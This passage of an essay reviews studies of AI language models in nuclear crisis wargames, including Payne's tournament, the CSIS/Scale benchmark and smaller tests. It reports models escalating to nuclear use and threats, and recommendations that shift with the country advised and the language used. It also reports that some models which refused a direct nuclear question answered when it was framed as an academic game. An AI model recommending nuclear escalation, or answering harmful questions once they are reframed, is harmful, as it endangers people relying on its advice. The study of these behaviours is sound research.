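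| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it reached 450, "limited nuclear use", or higher | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Games in which it reached 850, a threat to destroy cities, or higher | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Games in which it reached full nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |
| Predictions within 50 points of the opponent's move | 66% | 59% | 51% |
| Average error of prediction, in points | 85 | 97 | 149 |
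| Predictions at least 200 points too low | 6% | 11% | 8% |

At least one side reached a score of 450 in 95% of the games. Payne describes this as tactical nuclear use, but the count seems to include threats too, because a threat to destroy cities scores 850 even if no weapon is fired. He notes that three such threats came without earlier nuclear use. If those were in three separate games and no nuclear weapon was fired later in any of them, the share of games with actual use would drop to 17 in 21, or 81%, which is still extraordinarily high compared with the human record since 1945.

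Full nuclear war was rarer and mostly accidental. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a less severe choice. Gemini chose it once. No model took any of the eight steps that involved a concession, even when losing. Nuclear attacks and the gravest threats seldom made an opponent back down. Opponents did so after four of the 28 such turns that Payne could check.

The scale makes the prediction scores look better than they are. Every conventional action lies between 3 and 100, so a model that predicted limited sanctions (20) when the opponent launched a ground offensive with sustained bombardment (70) still counts as within 50 points. But between 250 and 950, neighbouring steps are at least 100 points apart, so a near miss there looks like a large error. Payne also gives no score for a simple alternative method, such as predicting that the opponent will repeat its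 last move.

The models' worst prediction errors are more useful to study than their averages. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear use 17% of the time and lost every game against the other two models. In games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it reached that level every time and won three-quarters of them. Because GPT-5.2 had made threats and then held back, Gemini judged that it was bluffing and predicted an all-out conventional attack just before GPT-5.2 turned to nuclear weapons. Human analysts can make the same mistake when they predict a government's behaviour from its habits after its incentives have changed.

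### What the rules rewarded

The rules of Payne's games rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more escalatory step usually gained territory, which determined the winner. Both sides lost forces in a nuclear strike, but civilian deaths did not count against either side's score. The models received one briefing stating that whoever struck first would "likely survive and dominate", and another stating that "all options must be considered".

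The first-strike scenario shows how the wording of an intelligence assessment can affect a player's decisions. The scenario text said that intelligence agencies had "high confidence" the enemy was about to attack, but the description of the opponent rated confidence in the intelligence as "moderate with significant gaps". Claude, playing against Gemini, picked up the second phrase, reasoned that acting on flawed intelligence could start the war it was trying to prevent, and began by pulling its forces back. In another game, Gemini repeated the scenario's warning that the time to strike was running out, and launched everything on turn 4. The two faced different opponents, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. Still, the example is a good reason to give a president one clear statement of confidence.

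Payne warns that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios that contained them. A critic at War on the Rocks (2026) objects that the study offers little help in understanding nuclear conflict controlled by humans. That objection is fair when it comes to forecasting, but the tournament is still good evidence that a model can look restrained in one test and not in another, which matters to anyone who wants to use models as advisers.

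### Changing the question

If the rules and the wording explain so much, the next step is to vary them systematically, as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) did in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, at CSIS with the company Scale AI. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers changed which country was making the decision and added sentences that raised the pressure. They asked eight AI models every question five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers.

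The models chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of answers about escalation. They chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23%, depending on the model.

GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies, which makes the contrast with Payne's results striking. Part of the difference comes from the number of decisions. GPT-5.2 made about 20 in each of Payne's games, and even a 2% chance of nuclear use per decision would lead to nuclear use in about a third of such games. It reached that level of escalation in 64% of them. The rest of the difference presumably comes from deadlines, scoring, an opponent that retaliates, and the threats that Payne's count includes. Neither figure is the model's "true" rate, because the rate depends on the situation.

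The same model also often gave different answers to the same question. All five of a model's answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options, so an official who asked only once could get either.

The models' choices depended more on which country they were advising than on added pressure. They chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, while the sentences that added pressure raised the rate by at most eight percentage points. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of the difference between countries may be sensible, since states have different nuclear doctrines. In a smaller check, a quarter of the answers given on China's behalf cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But a model that relies on a published promise can't help an analyst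 find out whether China would keep it.

A small, informal test shows how misleading a simulated China could be. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) had models play a country and decide whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of that country's civilians, when the strike would kill 1,000 on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck China in 10 of 12 runs when playing the United States, but never struck the United States when playing China with the same prompt wording. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. An American planner who used Sonnet to represent Beijing would have faced an unnaturally forgiving opponent, and would have had no reason to suspect it after running the model only as China.

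Models' recommendations can also depend on language and wording. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same invented conflict and changed only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several had refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use and took part only when the question was presented as a move in an academic game. In a simulated non-nuclear crisis over Greenland, *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) found that all eight models escalated more after coercive language, and that an emphasis on law and self-determination strongly reduced escalation.

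League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game between two nuclear-armed states with AI players, and the subtitle of their paper, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, is "We Don't Know." These experiments partly answer the question. Models differ under identical conditions, so the model has some effect, but deadlines, countries and languages can each change the result.

### Comparing the designs

| Study | Size | Realism | What players could lose | Dependence on wording |
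|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 29 people in two games | Experienced officials, but a scripted rival and a fixed menu | Colleagues' respect | Hard to judge; one version of each briefing |
| Lin-Greenberg | 28 people in seven teams | Free choice of response, but no opponent | Colleagues' respect | Hard to judge; the survey gave a similar result |
| *AI Arms and Influence* | 21 games, 329 turns | A live opponent, deception and accidents, but victory by territory | Nothing | Apparently strong, especially for deadlines |
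| Jensen and colleagues | 151 scenarios, about 380,000 answers | Real countries, but single multiple-choice questions | Nothing | Measured directly, and large for the choice of country |

The sample sizes are not comparable. Asking the eight models another 380,000 questions would show more precisely how they answer, but it would not help predict what Xi would do. Lin-Greenberg's 28 players are a tiny sample, but all had military experience, and some might one day help draft a real plan.

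Lin-Greenberg cautions that players in human war games may take more risks than they would in a real crisis, because nothing terrible happens if they are wrong. But Thomas Schelling, who planned many government games, thought a scenario could come to seem real to people immersed in it. Payne suggests that AI models may consider nuclear war so readily because they lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev.

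Cohen (2026) argues in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that even a model that could mirror human decisions in a game would not capture "how weird people are". This objection is strongest for nuclear crises, where one unusual person can matter more than the average of thousands. A simulation of the average Soviet officer in September 1983 might well have missed Stanislav Petrov's decision to report a missile warning as a false alarm.

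### Using a game to challenge an estimate

*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that AI is valuable in this work for mapping possible pathways, not for predicting outcomes. The same is true of games with human players. Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, goes further, arguing that no game that relies on language models should inform policy or crisis decisions without an auditable case that it is safe to use that way. That rule is too strict for a game that only produces a list of things to check, but it is sound for one whose results would go to a president.

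Suppose that after the explosion near the reef the US Navy wants to jam the remaining Chinese boats. Analysts have written that Beijing would probably see the jamming as self-defence. They could test that judgement like this:

1. *Write down the estimate before the game.* The analysts record the probability, their confidence, and the assumption they would least like to lose. Here it is that Chinese commanders will realise the jamming is aimed only at the boats.
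2. *Vary one piece of knowledge.* In half the games, the American team knows that the boats switch to autonomous control when they lose contact. In the other half it does not.
3. *Give China its own players.* Specialists on the PLA who did not write the estimate make China's decisions, with no script. Other people decide what each move achieves.
4. *Record both meanings.* After every move, one team writes what it intended and the other writes what it thinks happened. A misreading is a mismatch between the two notes.
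5. *Repeat the game with new teams.* If language models play as well, the organisers run each version many times, swap the countries, change the language, reorder the options and allow "none of the above".
6. *Take the surprises back to the intelligence.* For each unexpected reading, analysts ask what evidence would exist if real Chinese commanders were likely to share it, and look for that evidence.

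The separation in the third step is especially important with language models. Matlin warns that a model can determine both what a player attempts and what happens as a result, so a tendency to predict escalation could affect the game twice.

If the team playing China interprets the jamming as an attack on nuclear communications in four games out of ten, analysts should barely change their estimate of the chance that Beijing would do the same. They should not report that chance as 40%. The players knew little about China's networks that the analysts didn't, so the result is about as likely whether or not Beijing would interpret the jamming that way (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

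The analysts can now ask whether the boats share a radio network with China's missile forces, which they had not asked before. An intercept showing a shared network would be real evidence and could change the estimate a great deal. If the analysts find nothing either way, the Navy can still act on the possibility by jamming a narrower band of frequencies or by telling Beijing beforehand which boats it means to stop.
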